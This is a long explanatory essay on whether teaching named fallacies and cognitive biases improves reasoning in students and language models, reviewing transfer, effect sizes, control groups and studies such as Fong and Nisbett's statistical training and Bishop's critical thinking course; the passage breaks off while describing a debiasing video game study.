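# Does Teaching Named Reasoning Errors Improve Reasoning in Students and Language Models?

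## What an error category is and what counts as better reasoning

Teachers have long taught reasoning by showing students named mistakes. Aristotle listed thirteen types of fallacy in his *Sophistical Refutations*, Irving Copi's 1961 textbook *Introduction to Logic* explained eighteen, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives 231 names. Critical thinking courses still use such lists, along with newer ones of biases, which are persistent tendencies to misjudge evidence. Teachers hope that a student who can name a mistake will notice it in other people's arguments and avoid it in her own. More recently, researchers have tried the same approach with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They write the names of errors into a model's instructions or train it on examples of bad reasoning.

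Whether teaching named reasoning errors works depends a good deal on what counts as teaching them and what counts as better reasoning. One teacher might hand out a bare list of names and test students on the same examples the next day, while another might explain each mistake at length and test students on unfamiliar problems a year later. Both may find that scores went up, but the two results would mean quite different things.

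### What a lesson on errors contains

An error category is a named kind of faulty reasoning that covers many particular cases. Suppose a town puts up new street lamps, burglaries fall from 200 to 150 the next year, and the mayor credits the lamps. But police may have arrested a busy gang that year, residents may have bought alarms, or burglaries may have been unusually high the year before. The mayor has inferred a cause from the order of events, an error that logicians call *post hoc ergo propter hoc* ("after this, therefore because of this"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* illustrates it with a claim that unemployment fell because the government had dropped a gasoline tax two quarters earlier. The category is attractive because one lesson might cover both cases, even though their subjects are unrelated.

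Error categories are imprecise and don't cover every mistake. Many common mistakes have no name; the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of subtracting five from thirteen and getting seven. Philosophers also disagree about what a fallacy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts with a working definition of a fallacy as an argument that seems better than it is, then describes several rival theories. And many arguments that have the form of a fallacy are good. Most appeals to authority, for instance, are reasonable because most of the authorities people cite know their subject.

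A lesson about the mayor can contain a label, an explanation or an erroneous example, in any combination.

The label is the name of the error category, attached to the example without explaining what is wrong. A student who sees "post hoc" beside the mayor's claim learns that the reasoning is bad and what kind of error it contains.

An explanation covers why the reasoning fails and what correct reasoning would be. In the mayor's case, a teacher might explain that burglaries could have fallen anyway, so the town needs some idea of what would have happened without the lamps. It could compare the streets that got lamps with similar streets that did not, or compare its burglary figures with those of a neighboring town that added no lamps. The teacher can explain this without using the Latin name, or any name, for the error.

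An erroneous example is a worked solution that contains a mistake, which the learner studies, explains or corrects. The mayor's reasoning would appear as a series of steps: 200 burglaries before the lamps, 150 after, therefore the lamps prevented 50. The first two steps are true but the third does not follow, and the student has to find that mistake. Some researchers define the term more strictly than others. *The influence of the order and congruency*, on the order in which learners study correct and faulty solutions, requires only one incorrect step. *Learning from errors?*, on the teaching of medical statistics, also includes a common misconception, prompts for students to explain the problem to themselves, and the correct solution. The narrower definition separates the mistake from the correction. If students improve after a lesson that includes both, nobody can tell which one helped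 them.

Separating the label from the explanation matters for the same reason. Schwartz, a critic of label-based textbooks quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, complains that they tend to stop before the hard part, which is giving criteria for deciding whether a label applies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. Anthony Blair argued in 1995 that fallacies are worth teaching, provided the teacher explains which standard of good argument each one violates. A course that met Blair's condition would teach labels and explanations together, so its success would be weak evidence that the labels themselves help.

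### Five levels of transfer

Transfer is better performance on tasks that differ from those in the training. How much they differ matters, so we distinguish five levels, each with a test for a student who has studied the lamps.

1. Trained items. The student gets the lamps again, or another case from the lesson.
2. The same error in new content. A school changes its breakfast menu, test scores rise, and the principal credits the breakfast. The question comes in the same class and looks like the exercises.
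3. The same error in a new setting, without a reminder. Months later a cousin recovers from a cold after drinking herbal tea and recommends the tea. Nobody has mentioned fallacies.
4. Untaught errors. The lessons covered only mistakes about causes, and the student now reads an article that draws conclusions about a whole country from a poll of twelve people.
5. Reasoning in general. The task contains no planted mistake. The student designs a fair comparison, weighs conflicting evidence or takes a test of logic.

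Memory alone can produce a gain on trained items. In *Transfer of Learning*, Perkins and Salomon (1992) call such a gain ordinary learning. They concede that no absolute line separates ordinary learning from transfer, since even a repeated question comes at a different time of day.

Transfer to new content is usually called near transfer. *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* describes a near-transfer problem as one with a new cover story that needs the same solution procedure. The remaining levels are all kinds of far transfer, meaning transfer to tasks that differ in structure, setting or subject. Little and Bjork (2026), in *A Special Issue Introduction*, treat near transfer as a sign that the learner has retained something and far transfer as a sign that she has understood it.

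A well-known pair of puzzles shows why the words "without a reminder" matter. People first read a story about a general who must take a fortress, but the roads to it are mined and a large force would set off the mines. The general splits the army into small groups that arrive by many roads at once. The reader must later work out how a doctor can destroy a tumor with rays that, at full strength, would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way in. The answer is to aim many weak rays from different directions. In *The effect of spatial structures on analogical problem solving*, Hashemi and Tubau (2025) ask for a solution, then hint that the earlier story is relevant and ask again, counting the two sets of answers separately. A person who succeeds only after the hint knew the principle but did not think to use it. Little and Bjork make the same distinction when they write that transfer takes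 both the ability to reason about how examples relate and the knowledge of when to do so. A quiz headed "Find the fallacy" tells students when to apply what they know, but the cousin with the tea gives them no such cue.

Perkins and Salomon describe two routes by which learning transfers, and they use these to explain why gains might appear at one level and not at another. On the "low road", a situation resembles the practice closely enough to trigger a practiced response, as when a driver finds the steering wheel and gears of a rented truck familiar. On the "high road", the learner deliberately abstracts a principle and looks for places to apply it. The breakfast question probably needs only the low road. The poll of twelve people does not look like the lamps, so a student who gets it right because of the lamps lesson must have learned something more abstract from it, such as a habit of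 asking what else could explain the evidence.

Near and far transfer are intuitive notions with no strict measure, as Perkins and Salomon say. They are unsure how to classify two puzzles with identical logic but different stories. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), by the psychologists Barnett and Ceci, sets out nine dimensions along which a test can differ from the lesson. By Little and Bjork's account, these include the field of knowledge, the physical place, the time that has passed and the social context. A quiz on the breakfast case given a year after the lesson is near in subject but far in time. Barnett and Ceci conclude that giving a single figure for the size of far transfer is misguided. The same caution applies to any claim that teaching errors "transfers" if the claim doesn't specify what it transfers to.

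### Recognition and avoidance

Recognition is spotting an error in reasoning that someone else presents, and avoidance is not committing the error in one's own reasoning. The traditional case for studying fallacies doesn't distinguish the two, but a student can easily do the first without the second. She may mark the mayor's claim wrong on a quiz and then, as treasurer of the chess club, conclude that her new poster caused a rise in membership. She was looking for a mistake on the quiz, but she liked her conclusion about the poster and had no particular reason to look for a mistake in it.

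Recognition and avoidance also need different tests. In a recognition test, the learner reads a passage and judges whether its reasoning is wrong and, if so, how. Some passages must be sound, or a student who objects to everything would get full marks. In an avoidance test, the learner gets the burglary figures without the mayor's argument and has to say what follows from them.

Avoidance is the more important of the two for most purposes, but it is harder to grade. Bad reasoning can lead to true conclusions, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. If the lamps really did cut burglary, a student who concludes this from the two totals alone is right but has made the same mistake as the mayor, and a grader who sees only her answer will give her credit. The grader needs either to see the reasoning or to use problems on which the error reliably leads to a wrong answer.

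### Effect size

Researchers who compare a trained group with an untrained one usually report an effect size, so that results from different tests can sit on one scale. The common version, *d*, is the difference between the two averages in units of the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average:

*d* = (average of trained group − average of untrained group) ÷ standard deviation

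The standard deviation here usually combines the spread within both groups. A related measure, *g*, reduces *d* slightly because *d* tends to be too large in small samples. It is usually calculated by multiplying *d* by 1 − 3/(4*N* − 9), where *N* is the total number of people. With two groups of 20, this lowers *d* by about 2 percent, so *d* and *g* are interchangeable for most purposes.

If *g* = 0.26 and scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average trained student scores higher than about 60 percent of untrained students, compared with 50 percent if training had no effect. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, the difference is 0.26 × 15, or 3.9 points. The groups still overlap heavily, so a randomly chosen trained student scores higher than a randomly chosen untrained student only about 57 times in 100.

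How impressive an effect size is depends on what the test measured. A *g* of 0.26 would be remarkable for reasoning in general, months later, but disappointing on trained items. The effect size also depends on how much the test-takers' scores vary. A 3.9-point gain gives a *g* of 0.26 when the standard deviation is 15 points, but 0.39 in a class of very similar students with a standard deviation of 10.

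### The same tests for language models

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its behavior depends on its parameters, a very large set of numbers adjusted during a first round of training on huge amounts of text. There are two main ways to teach the model about errors after this training.

Prompting means putting the lesson in the text that the model receives with the question. The prompt might contain a label ("avoid post hoc reasoning"), an explanation, or the mayor's faulty argument as an example. Prompting does not change the model's parameters, so the lesson is lost once the prompt is removed. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a chosen set of examples, perhaps several thousand arguments, each with a label or correction attached. It changes the parameters, so the effects last. With either method, the model may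 write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text before its answer. Researchers can check the trace to see whether the model avoided the error, much as they would check a student's working.

The five levels carry over to fine-tuned models fairly well.

| Level | Test for a fine-tuned model |
|---|---|
| Trained items | Questions from the fine-tuning data |
| Same error, new content | Held-out test: questions from the same collection that researchers set aside before training |
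| Same error, new setting, no reminder | Out-of-domain test: the error turns up in another subject or type of task, and the prompt does not mention errors |
| Untaught errors | Questions on error categories that researchers kept out of the fine-tuning data |
| Reasoning in general | Out-of-domain tests in, say, mathematics or science, with no planted error |

Prompting fits less well because a prompt that names the error is a reminder given during the test. Success with such a prompt is therefore closer to solving the tumor puzzle after the hint than before it.

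An out-of-domain test covers subjects or task types that are absent from the fine-tuning data. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, point out that outsiders often cannot inspect the text from a large model's first round of training, so a question absent from the fine-tuning data may still have appeared in that earlier text. They add that "domain" has no precise definition. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey of models that grade other models' answers, distinguishes questions that are harder or differently worded within one subject from questions about another subject. Only the second kind is out-of-domain as the term is used here.

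One such test is also not enough. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* that there is no reason to assume in advance that a model that copes with one kind of unfamiliar material will cope with another, and they recommend using several tests.

### Equal time and equal data

Suppose a teacher tests students before and after a course on fallacies, sees their scores rise and credits the course. The teacher is reasoning like the mayor. The scores could also have risen because the students grew older, took other courses or had already seen the test once. A control group takes the same tests over the same months without the course, so its scores show how much of the rise would have happened anyway.

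A control group that does nothing is a weak comparison. If the trained students spend ten extra hours on arguments, the extra time alone may explain their improvement. The control group should spend those ten hours on something else that might plausibly improve reasoning, such as practice problems with correct solutions, and should also expect to improve. *Is the Effect of Aerobic Exercise on Cognition a Placebo Effect?* states the general rule that the control condition must match the training in everything, including people's expectations, except the critical ingredient. *Controlling for Placebo Effects in Computerized Cognitive Training Studies* applies this rule to brain-training programs and rejects classes in office software as a full control, because people may not expect a spreadsheet course to improve their thinking.

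The right control depends on the claim being tested. To find out whether labels help, researchers should give both groups the same examples and explanations but give only one group the labels. To find out whether erroneous examples help, they should give one group erroneous examples and the other correct ones.

Models don't have expectations of this kind, but a fair comparison must equalize their training data. A model trained on 10,000 labeled fallacies may outperform the original simply because it has seen 10,000 more examples of argument or learned the format of the test. It should be compared with a copy of the same model fine-tuned on as many examples without the labels or without the errors. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) follows this pattern in its experiments on school mathematics. Every fine-tuning set has 30,000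 examples, and each training run is repeated three times with different random settings so that a lucky run isn't mistaken for a better method. Matching the number of examples may still not be enough when one set includes long corrections and the other only short answers, because the first contains far more text. For prompts, a fair comparison is an instruction of similar length to reason carefully, without naming any error.

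## Three views of what teaching errors achieves

Psychologists and teachers have drawn three conclusions about what lessons on reasoning achieve. On the abstract-rule view, people can learn a general rule of reasoning and apply it to subjects the lesson didn't cover. On the narrow-learning view, people mostly get better at the tasks they practiced, and the gains shrink quickly as the task changes. The practice view is mainly about how to teach, so someone could hold it together with either of the others. Its supporters think that students improve by working through many cases, finding out where they went wrong and understanding why, and that a course could drop the names of the errors and lose little.

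### The abstract-rule view

Plato thought that training in arithmetic made even dull students quicker at other subjects. Psychologists rejected claims of this kind for much of the twentieth century, but Nisbett, Fong and colleagues (1987) argued in *Teaching reasoning* that even brief training in formal rules may improve how people reason about everyday life.

They start from the idea that people already have rough versions of some rules. Most people would trust a hundred reviews of a hotel over one friend's opinion, whether or not they have taken statistics. This intuition reflects the law of large numbers, which says that a larger random sample is likely to resemble its population more closely. The matching error category is generalizing from too few cases, as in the article that relied on a poll of twelve people. If the intuition is one abstract rule rather than separate habits for hotels,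 dice and so on, then a teacher should be able to improve people's reasoning everywhere the rule applies by teaching it once.

Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986), in *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, tested this in four experiments. In the first, 347 adults and high school students wrote answers to 18 problems, 15 of which the law of large numbers was relevant to. In one problem, a man named Keith plays two slot machines for a couple of minutes each and decides that an old man who has played them for years is wrong about which one pays better. A good answer points out that Keith has seen only a handful of plays. A third of the problems, including this one, involved obvious chance. Another third concerned things that can be measured, such as sports results or car repairs, and the rest concerned personal judgments, such as how much a student would like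 a college.

The researchers assigned people at random to one of five conditions.

| Training | Answers that used statistical reasoning | Share of those answers that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition of the law, with a brief example | 44% | 58% |
| Four pages on sampling, plus a demonstration with an urn of gumballs | 56% | 67% |
| Three worked problems | 54% | 66% |
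| Both the sampling lesson and the worked problems | 64% | 71% |

All three worked problems concerned measurable things, yet people improved about as much on problems about chance and personal judgment. To look at this more closely, the researchers randomly divided 166 undergraduates into four groups in the second experiment. One group got no training, and each of the other three got the sampling lesson and a different type of worked problem. The trained groups used statistical reasoning in 72 to 81 percent of their answers, against 53 percent for the untrained group, and their advantage was no larger on the type of problem they had studied.

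The training seems to have done more than remind people of statistics. People who got only the definition were also reminded of it, and they did no better than people who got nothing. The training also raised the quality of the statistical answers, which a reminder alone would probably not do.

A more serious worry is that everyone took the test straight after the lesson, and trained people read in the test booklet that the law might help. This was like solving the tumor puzzle after the hint. Fong and colleagues removed the hint in their fourth experiment. They telephoned 193 men from an introductory statistics course, half in the first week of term and half in the last, supposedly to survey their opinions on sports. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year, the best first-year player, usually does worse in his second season. A statistical answer is that an exceptional year usually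 includes some luck, which is unlikely to repeat. Such answers rose from 16 percent at the start of term to 37 percent at the end, and from 50 to 70 percent on a similar question about batting averages.

This is the best evidence of the four experiments for the abstract-rule view, because nobody suspected a connection with the course, but it is not overwhelming. Two other survey questions showed no gain, and Fong and colleagues had no explanation for that. The students called in the last week had also taken a term of other courses, and the researchers did not call a comparison group from outside the statistics class. In the first two experiments, the researchers deliberately chose problems that some untrained people already answer statistically. The training may therefore have strengthened a rule that people already had, which is easier than teaching them a new one.

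Fong and Nisbett (1991), in *Immediate and delayed transfer of training effects in statistical reasoning*, tested whether the gains last. They taught the law of large numbers with examples from one of two fairly narrow domains, sports or ability testing, then tested people in either domain, immediately or two weeks later. Immediately after training, people did as well in the untrained domain as in the trained one. Two weeks later, performance held up in the trained domain but dropped significantly in the untrained one, though people still did better there than those without training. Memory tests suggested that people had retained the rule itself and were not just comparing new problems with remembered examples.

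Both sides can cite this result. The lesson helped in a domain it had not covered, and some of that benefit lasted. But an immediate test alone would have made the learning look much more general than it was.

Longer training may improve reasoning more. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett compared students of psychology, medicine, law and chemistry. Psychology and medical students, but not chemistry students, improved at statistical reasoning and at reasoning about confounded variables, which are possible causes that change together, like the mayor's lamps and the arrest of the gang. This fits what the programs teach, since psychologists and doctors constantly deal with uncertain evidence about people. However, students choose their own programs, and several years of graduate school involve much more than learning abstract rules.

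The abstract-rule view predicts that a language model fine-tuned on *post hoc* arguments about city politics will make the error less often in medicine or finance, even when the prompt does not mention errors. A weaker version may be more plausible, in which initial training gives the model a rough form of the rule, and fine-tuning or a well-written prompt makes it apply that rule more consistently.

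### The narrow-learning view

Thorndike and Woodworth (1901), in *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, did much to make psychologists skeptical of general mental training. In one experiment, people estimated the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimeters and learned the true area after each guess. They improved over one to two thousand guesses. Thorndike and Woodworth then tested them on other shapes. With one exception, people improved less on shapes unlike the practiced ones than on similar shapes, and some did not improve on the tests at all. In another experiment, people practiced marking every word that contained both *e* and *s*, and took marking tests before and after.

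Skill at judging areas was uneven even within the practiced range. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimeters for areas of 41 square centimeters but only 3.1 for areas of 42. Each figure is based on ten guesses, so this difference might be due to chance. But Thorndike and Woodworth found that chance could not plausibly explain the unevenness in four of the six sets of guesses they analyzed. They concluded that practice at one task improves performance on another only where the two tasks share identical elements.

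Thorndike and Woodworth thought the person who was the exception had noticed a consistent error in his or her guesses and formed a habit of correcting for it, which was useful for any shape. This is only one person, but the case is relevant to teaching errors because knowledge of a recurring mistake carried over.

Estimating areas is very different from evaluating arguments. Cheng, Holyoak, Nisbett and Oliver (1986) provide evidence much closer to the classroom in *Pragmatic versus syntactic approaches to training deductive reasoning*. They gave students a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, both before and after a one-semester university course in logic.

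In the Wason task, people see four cards showing A, D, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule "if there is an A on one side, there is a 3 on the other" is true. They must turn over the A, because any number other than 3 on its back would break the rule, and the 7, because an A on its back would break it too. They don't need to turn over the 3, because the rule allows any letter on its back. Most people choose the A alone or the A and the 3. Only around 10 percent of people in Wason's early work chose the A and the 7.

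After the logic course, errors on four such puzzles fell by only about 3 percent, a change small enough to be chance. The course included about 40 hours of teaching and covered the inference that the 7 requires, from "if p then q" and "not q" to "not p." If a semester course that covers a rule doesn't help students use it on a small puzzle, an afternoon on the names of fallacies seems unlikely to help much.

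Still, Nisbett was an author of both this study and the work on large numbers, and he and his colleagues did not conclude that teaching rules is hopeless. People do much better on the card task when the rule is a familiar kind of requirement, such as a sealed letter needing a certain stamp. Cheng and Holyoak explained this with "pragmatic reasoning schemas," general rules about matters such as permission and obligation that people learn from experience. Psychology in Action's *Wason Selection Task (Part II)* places the theory between the idea that people reason with pure logic and the idea that they rely on memories of specific situations. On this account, the law of large numbers is teachable because people already use something like it, while the logician's "if" is harder to teach because they don't.

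Later work also makes the failure of the logic course look less general. *Does studying logic improve logical reasoning?* (Attridge, Aberdein and Inglis, 2016) points out that the card task may not be a valid measure of reasoning. Using a different measure, it found that logic students improved significantly if they had studied logic before, but not if they were new to it. *Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Graphical and Sentential Logic Teaching* (Stenning, 1995) found significant transfer from undergraduate logic courses to a range of verbal reasoning problems. So studying logic can improve reasoning, but a first course apparently doesn't do so reliably.

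In *How Can Educators Teach Critical Thinking?* (American Educator, 2020), the psychologist Daniel Willingham gives a different reason to expect narrow gains. He argues that thinking critically about a subject depends on knowing the subject. In the example of the mayor's street lamps, a student may know that she should look for other causes of the fall in burglaries, but to think of any, she has to know something about crime. She might need to know that a few gangs can commit many of the burglaries in a town, or that burglary figures fluctuate from year to year. Subjects also differ in what they count as good evidence, so "evaluate the evidence" means something different in a history class than in a mathematics class. Willingham advises teaching particular thinking skills within each subject, together with the knowledge they require.

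This seems right about many errors, but not equally right about all. Finding the hidden flaw in a medical trial takes far more expertise than seeing that twelve people are too few to represent a country.

The narrow-learning view could also apply to language models. Fine-tuning rewards whatever distinguishes good answers from bad ones in the data. That might be the structure of the argument, but it might equally be phrases like "ever since," the usual topics of textbook fallacies, or the format of the question. A model that relied on such phrases, topics or formats would score higher on held-out questions, which share them, but hardly any higher on out-of-domain questions. Lack of subject knowledge is a smaller obstacle for a model than for a student, because its initial training covers so much text, but the model may not use what it knows when an argument calls for it.

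### The practice view

In February 2026 the philosopher Michael Bishop explained in *Crafting a Critical Thinking Course that Sticks with Students* why he had stopped teaching informal fallacies. He and J. D. Trout had argued in a 2005 book that a good reasoning strategy is reliable, easy to use and useful. When Bishop applied these criteria to his own course, he dropped the rules of logic and probability because they are hard to use, and informal fallacies because he doubted they were useful.

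Bishop replaced them with simple rules, each with a rhyme. The causal rule is not to infer causation from correlation, and its rhyme is that causal arguments "have holes if they don't have controls." The regression rule is that extreme events tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, as when a Rookie of the Year has a less impressive second season. Students also learn to ignore money they can't get back and to compare any plan with the best alternative. They practice the rules on many different cases, with plenty of failure and feedback. Bishop says that students already know most of the rules but use them inconsistently. Defining a rule again would not help such a student, but repeatedly trying to apply it in different situations might. His field experiment found lasting gains on four of five rules.

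Bishop's course keeps some names, as in its Gambler's Fallacy Rule, but pairs them with instructions about what to do. A student who remembers what "post hoc" means can see what is wrong with the mayor's argument. If she has also learned to "look for a control", she can do so while planning her own chess club's posters. Such instructions might therefore help students avoid errors as well as recognize them.

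The success of Bishop's course does not show that he was right to drop fallacies. He acknowledges that his research gives no evidence on whether his class works better than other critical thinking classes. A traditional course with as much practice might do just as well.

Another objection to lists of fallacies is that the lists themselves are flawed. Kinkead (2021), in *Using fallacies to teach critical thinking*, notes that an appeal to popular opinion is also known as the bandwagon fallacy, the democratic fallacy and the appeal to the mob, among other names. Some names have changed their meaning. For John Locke, an *ad hominem* argument pressed a person with the consequences of his own principles, but today the term usually means an attack on the person. One argument can contain several fallacies, so classes get stuck debating which one it commits. Many mistakes also have no name, so a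 student who finds no match on the list has learned very little about whether the argument is sound.

Argument-Centered Education's *Logical Fallacies* cites the writing specialist John Bean, who warns that students readily forget fallacies' names and definitions when they learn them in the abstract. He recommends teaching fallacies as part of arguments about specific content.

Names can still help. Kinkead himself thinks that fallacies provide useful examples and a shared vocabulary, as long as the class discusses why an argument is bad. A teacher who has spent twenty minutes on the street lamps example can later write "post hoc" in a margin instead of a paragraph, because the name reminds the student of an explanation they already have.

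Practice also has limits. Owen and colleagues (2010), in *Putting brain training to the test*, gave 11,430 people six weeks of online exercises with feedback, in reasoning, memory and other skills. People improved at every exercise but not at an untrained reasoning task that the researchers considered closely related. Supporters of the practice view can reasonably reply that these people practiced puzzles, while Bishop's students practiced applying a stated principle to many kinds of case. But in doing so they concede that practice needs a principle to go with it.

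On the practice view, the useful parts of a language model's training data are the variety of cases, the corrections and the feedback on the model's own answers, so removing the errors' names should make almost no difference. Names could matter more in prompts. A student who has never met the term "post hoc" gets nothing from it, but a large model has probably processed many explanations of it in its initial training, so the name alone might be enough for the model to apply them.

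### Where the predictions differ

**How far do the gains carry?** If the abstract-rule view is right, reasoning should improve on new subjects and in new settings, without a reminder and after a delay. If the narrow-learning view is right, the gains should fade when the subject or setting changes, the reminder is removed, or time passes. The practice view is compatible with either outcome, but its supporters should expect varied practice to carry further than repeated practice on similar cases. One of Bishop's readers suspected that students who learn to spot errors about wasted money won't reason any better about free will. Bishop replied that the rule about comparing alternatives applies to any decision worth thinking about.

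The three views differ on what naming an error adds to the teaching. The practice view predicts that students who get the same cases and explanations will do about equally well with or without the names. On the abstract-rule view, a name could help students store and recall the rule. On the narrow-learning view, a name should help mainly when the test uses it. Fong and colleagues' definition-only group shows that a name and a one-sentence definition do little without training, but it doesn't show whether training works as well without the name.

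**Do learners become more accurate, or only more suspicious?** Someone who has learned a rule properly also knows when it doesn't apply, so the abstract-rule view predicts few false alarms. If learners have only picked up surface features, they will object to sound arguments that look like the faulty ones they studied. The practice view predicts that false alarms will depend on whether the practice included sound reasoning. Fong and colleagues found a little evidence for each prediction. On four of seven problems where a complaint about sample size would have been mistaken, false alarms were either very rare or about equally common in all groups. On the other three, about 16 percent of trained people made the complaint, compared with 10 percent of untrained people. In one of those three, a tax auditor's boss dismisses her findings from 4,000 randomly chosen returns and says that more returns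 would prove him right. People who had studied only the abstract rule were more likely to agree that 4,000 was too few than were people whose worked problems had included a large enough sample.

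## How far error training carries over in students

Fong and colleagues taught one rule to a few hundred people and saw it carry over to problems the lesson hadn't covered. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025) found 54 trials in education, with 10,941 participants in total, that randomly assigned students to lessons on biases. Across the 41 trials used for the estimate, the lessons on average made students less likely to commit a bias, with a *g* of 0.26. The 95 percent confidence interval, which shows roughly how far chance might have moved the average, runs from 0.14 to 0.39.

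The lessons seem to do some good, but the figure may overstate the benefit. Swaryandini and colleagues judged every study to have an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning flaws in design or reporting that could distort the result. They also found some risk of publication bias, the tendency for successful trials to be published more often than failed ones. Such problems inflate an effect more often than they shrink it.

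We also can't learn much about transfer from the average. Swaryandini and colleagues conclude that lessons can reduce bias on the tasks they target, but leave open whether students make better decisions outside the classroom. The *g* of 0.26 on targeted tasks mostly measures gains at the two lowest levels (trained items and the same error in new content). Gains at higher levels are probably smaller.

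The representativeness heuristic and confirmation bias are among the harder biases to reduce. The representativeness heuristic is judging how probable something is by how typical it looks. For example, people take a shy, bookish stranger for a librarian, although there are far more salespeople than librarians. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what one already believes. *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?*, a blog post by two of the reviewers prompted by Elon Musk's tweet that young people should learn about biases, reports that training hardly reduced confirmation bias. Like the chess club treasurer, students could recognize the error without avoiding it, and they still looked for evidence on their own side. Overconfidence fell much more when students got good feedback, perhaps because a student who was sure of ten answers but got only six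 right can easily see the mistake.

The same post reports that educational games did better than lectures and that teaching several biases together worked better than teaching one at a time. The University of Queensland's *Change my mind* (2025), a press release about the review, quotes the lead researcher as saying that training on a range of biases helped most. This is mildly encouraging for transfer, since a student who meets many errors has more chance to notice what they have in common. But studies that teach six biases probably also differ from studies that teach one in their length, materials and tests, so the number of biases may not explain the better results.

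### The same errors in new content

Bishop's critical thinking course, from which he dropped informal fallacies, produced much larger effects. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) followed 397 undergraduates at an American university, of whom 113 took the course and 284 took other introductory philosophy classes that didn't teach its five rules.

The teaching has two phases. In the commitment phase, students meet cases so easy that nearly everyone gets them right. In one, someone eats a candy bar, develops acne the next day and blames the chocolate. Most students see that this proves nothing, and their classmates soon persuade the rest. In the case for the rule about comparing alternatives, a person may choose one of three envelopes, opens the first, finds five dollars and takes it without looking in the others. With some prompting, the students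 work out the rule themselves and commit to it in front of the class.

In the recognition phase, which lasts for the rest of the semester, students learn to recognize when a rule applies. They get harder cases, in which they are less inclined to use it. A student who laughed at the chocolate argument may accept equally poor evidence about capital punishment because she likes the conclusion, or about an exercise program because it worked for her. The teacher then reminds her of the chocolate argument, and she has to explain why she is treating the two cases differently. The course mixes problems on different rules, so students can't assume that this week's problem needs this week's rule.

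Bishop and colleagues tested all the students at the start and end of the semester. Each question gave some facts and a conclusion, and students rated how strong a reason the facts gave for accepting the conclusion, from 1 (no reason) to 7 (a very strong reason). In the question on causes, Moldova passes an anti-crime law, crime falls by 3 percent over two years, and the conclusion is that the law worked. As with the mayor's street lamps, the facts give at best a weak reason. The trained students' average rating fell from 4.3 to 2.7, while the other students' average stayed at about 4.6. Sixteen months after the course, 94 of the students, 28 of them trained, answered new questions about the same rules.

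| Rule | Published *d*, end of semester | Published *d*, all three tests | Average rating at 16 months, trained and untrained | Gap at 16 months, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't infer causes from correlation alone | 0.91 | 0.83 | 3.4 and 5.0 | 0.97 |
| Expect extreme events to be followed by more ordinary ones | 1.42 | 0.96 | 3.2 and 4.3 | 0.64 |
| Ignore costs you can't recover | 2.01 | 1.00 | 1.9 and 4.2 | 1.32 |
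| Compare a plan with the best alternative | 1.35 | 1.06 | 2.3 and 5.0 | 1.52 |
| Don't expect independent events to even out (the gambler's fallacy) | 0.18 | 0.15 | 1.9 and 2.5 | 0.36 |

The published values of *d* measure how differently the two groups changed from test to test. The second set covers all three tests, so it reflects the large gains at the end of the semester as well as what remained later. The last column is a simpler measure of what remained, calculated from the averages and spreads that Bishop and colleagues report. On this measure, trained students kept a large advantage on three rules and a moderate one on the rule about extreme events, where the gap between the groups had shrunk by more than half since the end of the course. The gambler's fallacy question was too easy to show much improvement, since untrained students already rated the argument at about 2.3 before the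 semester began.

Even the moderate gap is more than twice the average effect in Swaryandini and colleagues' review, and it lasted more than a year. An earlier study by the same team, with 147 trained students and 248 others, found the same pattern up to 19 weeks after the course. It seems very likely that these students learned something durable, but it is less clear how much we can conclude about transfer from the tests.

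Students chose their own courses, and those who sign up for critical thinking may be keener to improve their reasoning than those who sign up for moral problems. But the two groups started with similar scores, and keenness alone seems unlikely to have cut the average rating of the argument about unrecoverable costs from 5.4 to 1.4 in one semester. Self-selection is a bigger worry at 16 months, when three quarters of the students didn't reply. Among those who did, the trained students had already been 0.8 points better on unrecoverable costs before the course, so the teaching didn't cause that part of their later advantage.

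Each test had only one question per rule, so the results depend heavily on the choice of question. The untrained students who replied at 16 months rated the argument about unrecoverable costs at 5.4 on the old question and 4.2 on the new one. Their reasoning probably hadn't improved, but the new question may have been easier. Another question might have produced a wider or narrower gap.

The most serious limitation for transfer is the format. Every test used the same layout of facts, conclusion and rating scale, and the invitation came from a team that included the students' old teacher, so former students had good reason to think of the course when they opened the survey. That makes the test closer to a quiz headed "Find the fallacy" than to an everyday conversation like the one with the cousin about herbal tea. It also measured whether students could recognize errors, not whether they avoided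 making them. Two of the questions contained sound arguments, to check that students hadn't merely become harder to convince. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits, including that the study can't isolate which part of the course produced the effect.

### A new setting without a reminder

To find out whether students use a lesson when nobody reminds them of it, researchers have to test them without their knowledge. In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019) did this with graduate business students at HEC Paris.

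The training was a video game that took 80 to 100 minutes. The player is an amateur detective looking for a missing neighbor who is caught up in a fraud at a pharmaceutical company, and makes decisions that are prone to three biases, including confirmation bias. After each episode, experts in the game define the biases, suggest ways to avoid them and give real examples, such as analysts' belief before the Iraq War that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Players then learn how biased their own decisions were and do practice problems with feedback. In one problem, they have to work out how to test whether honey made a cake turn out well, when the baker had also changed the fat and the flour. The answer is to bake it again without the honey and keep the other changes.

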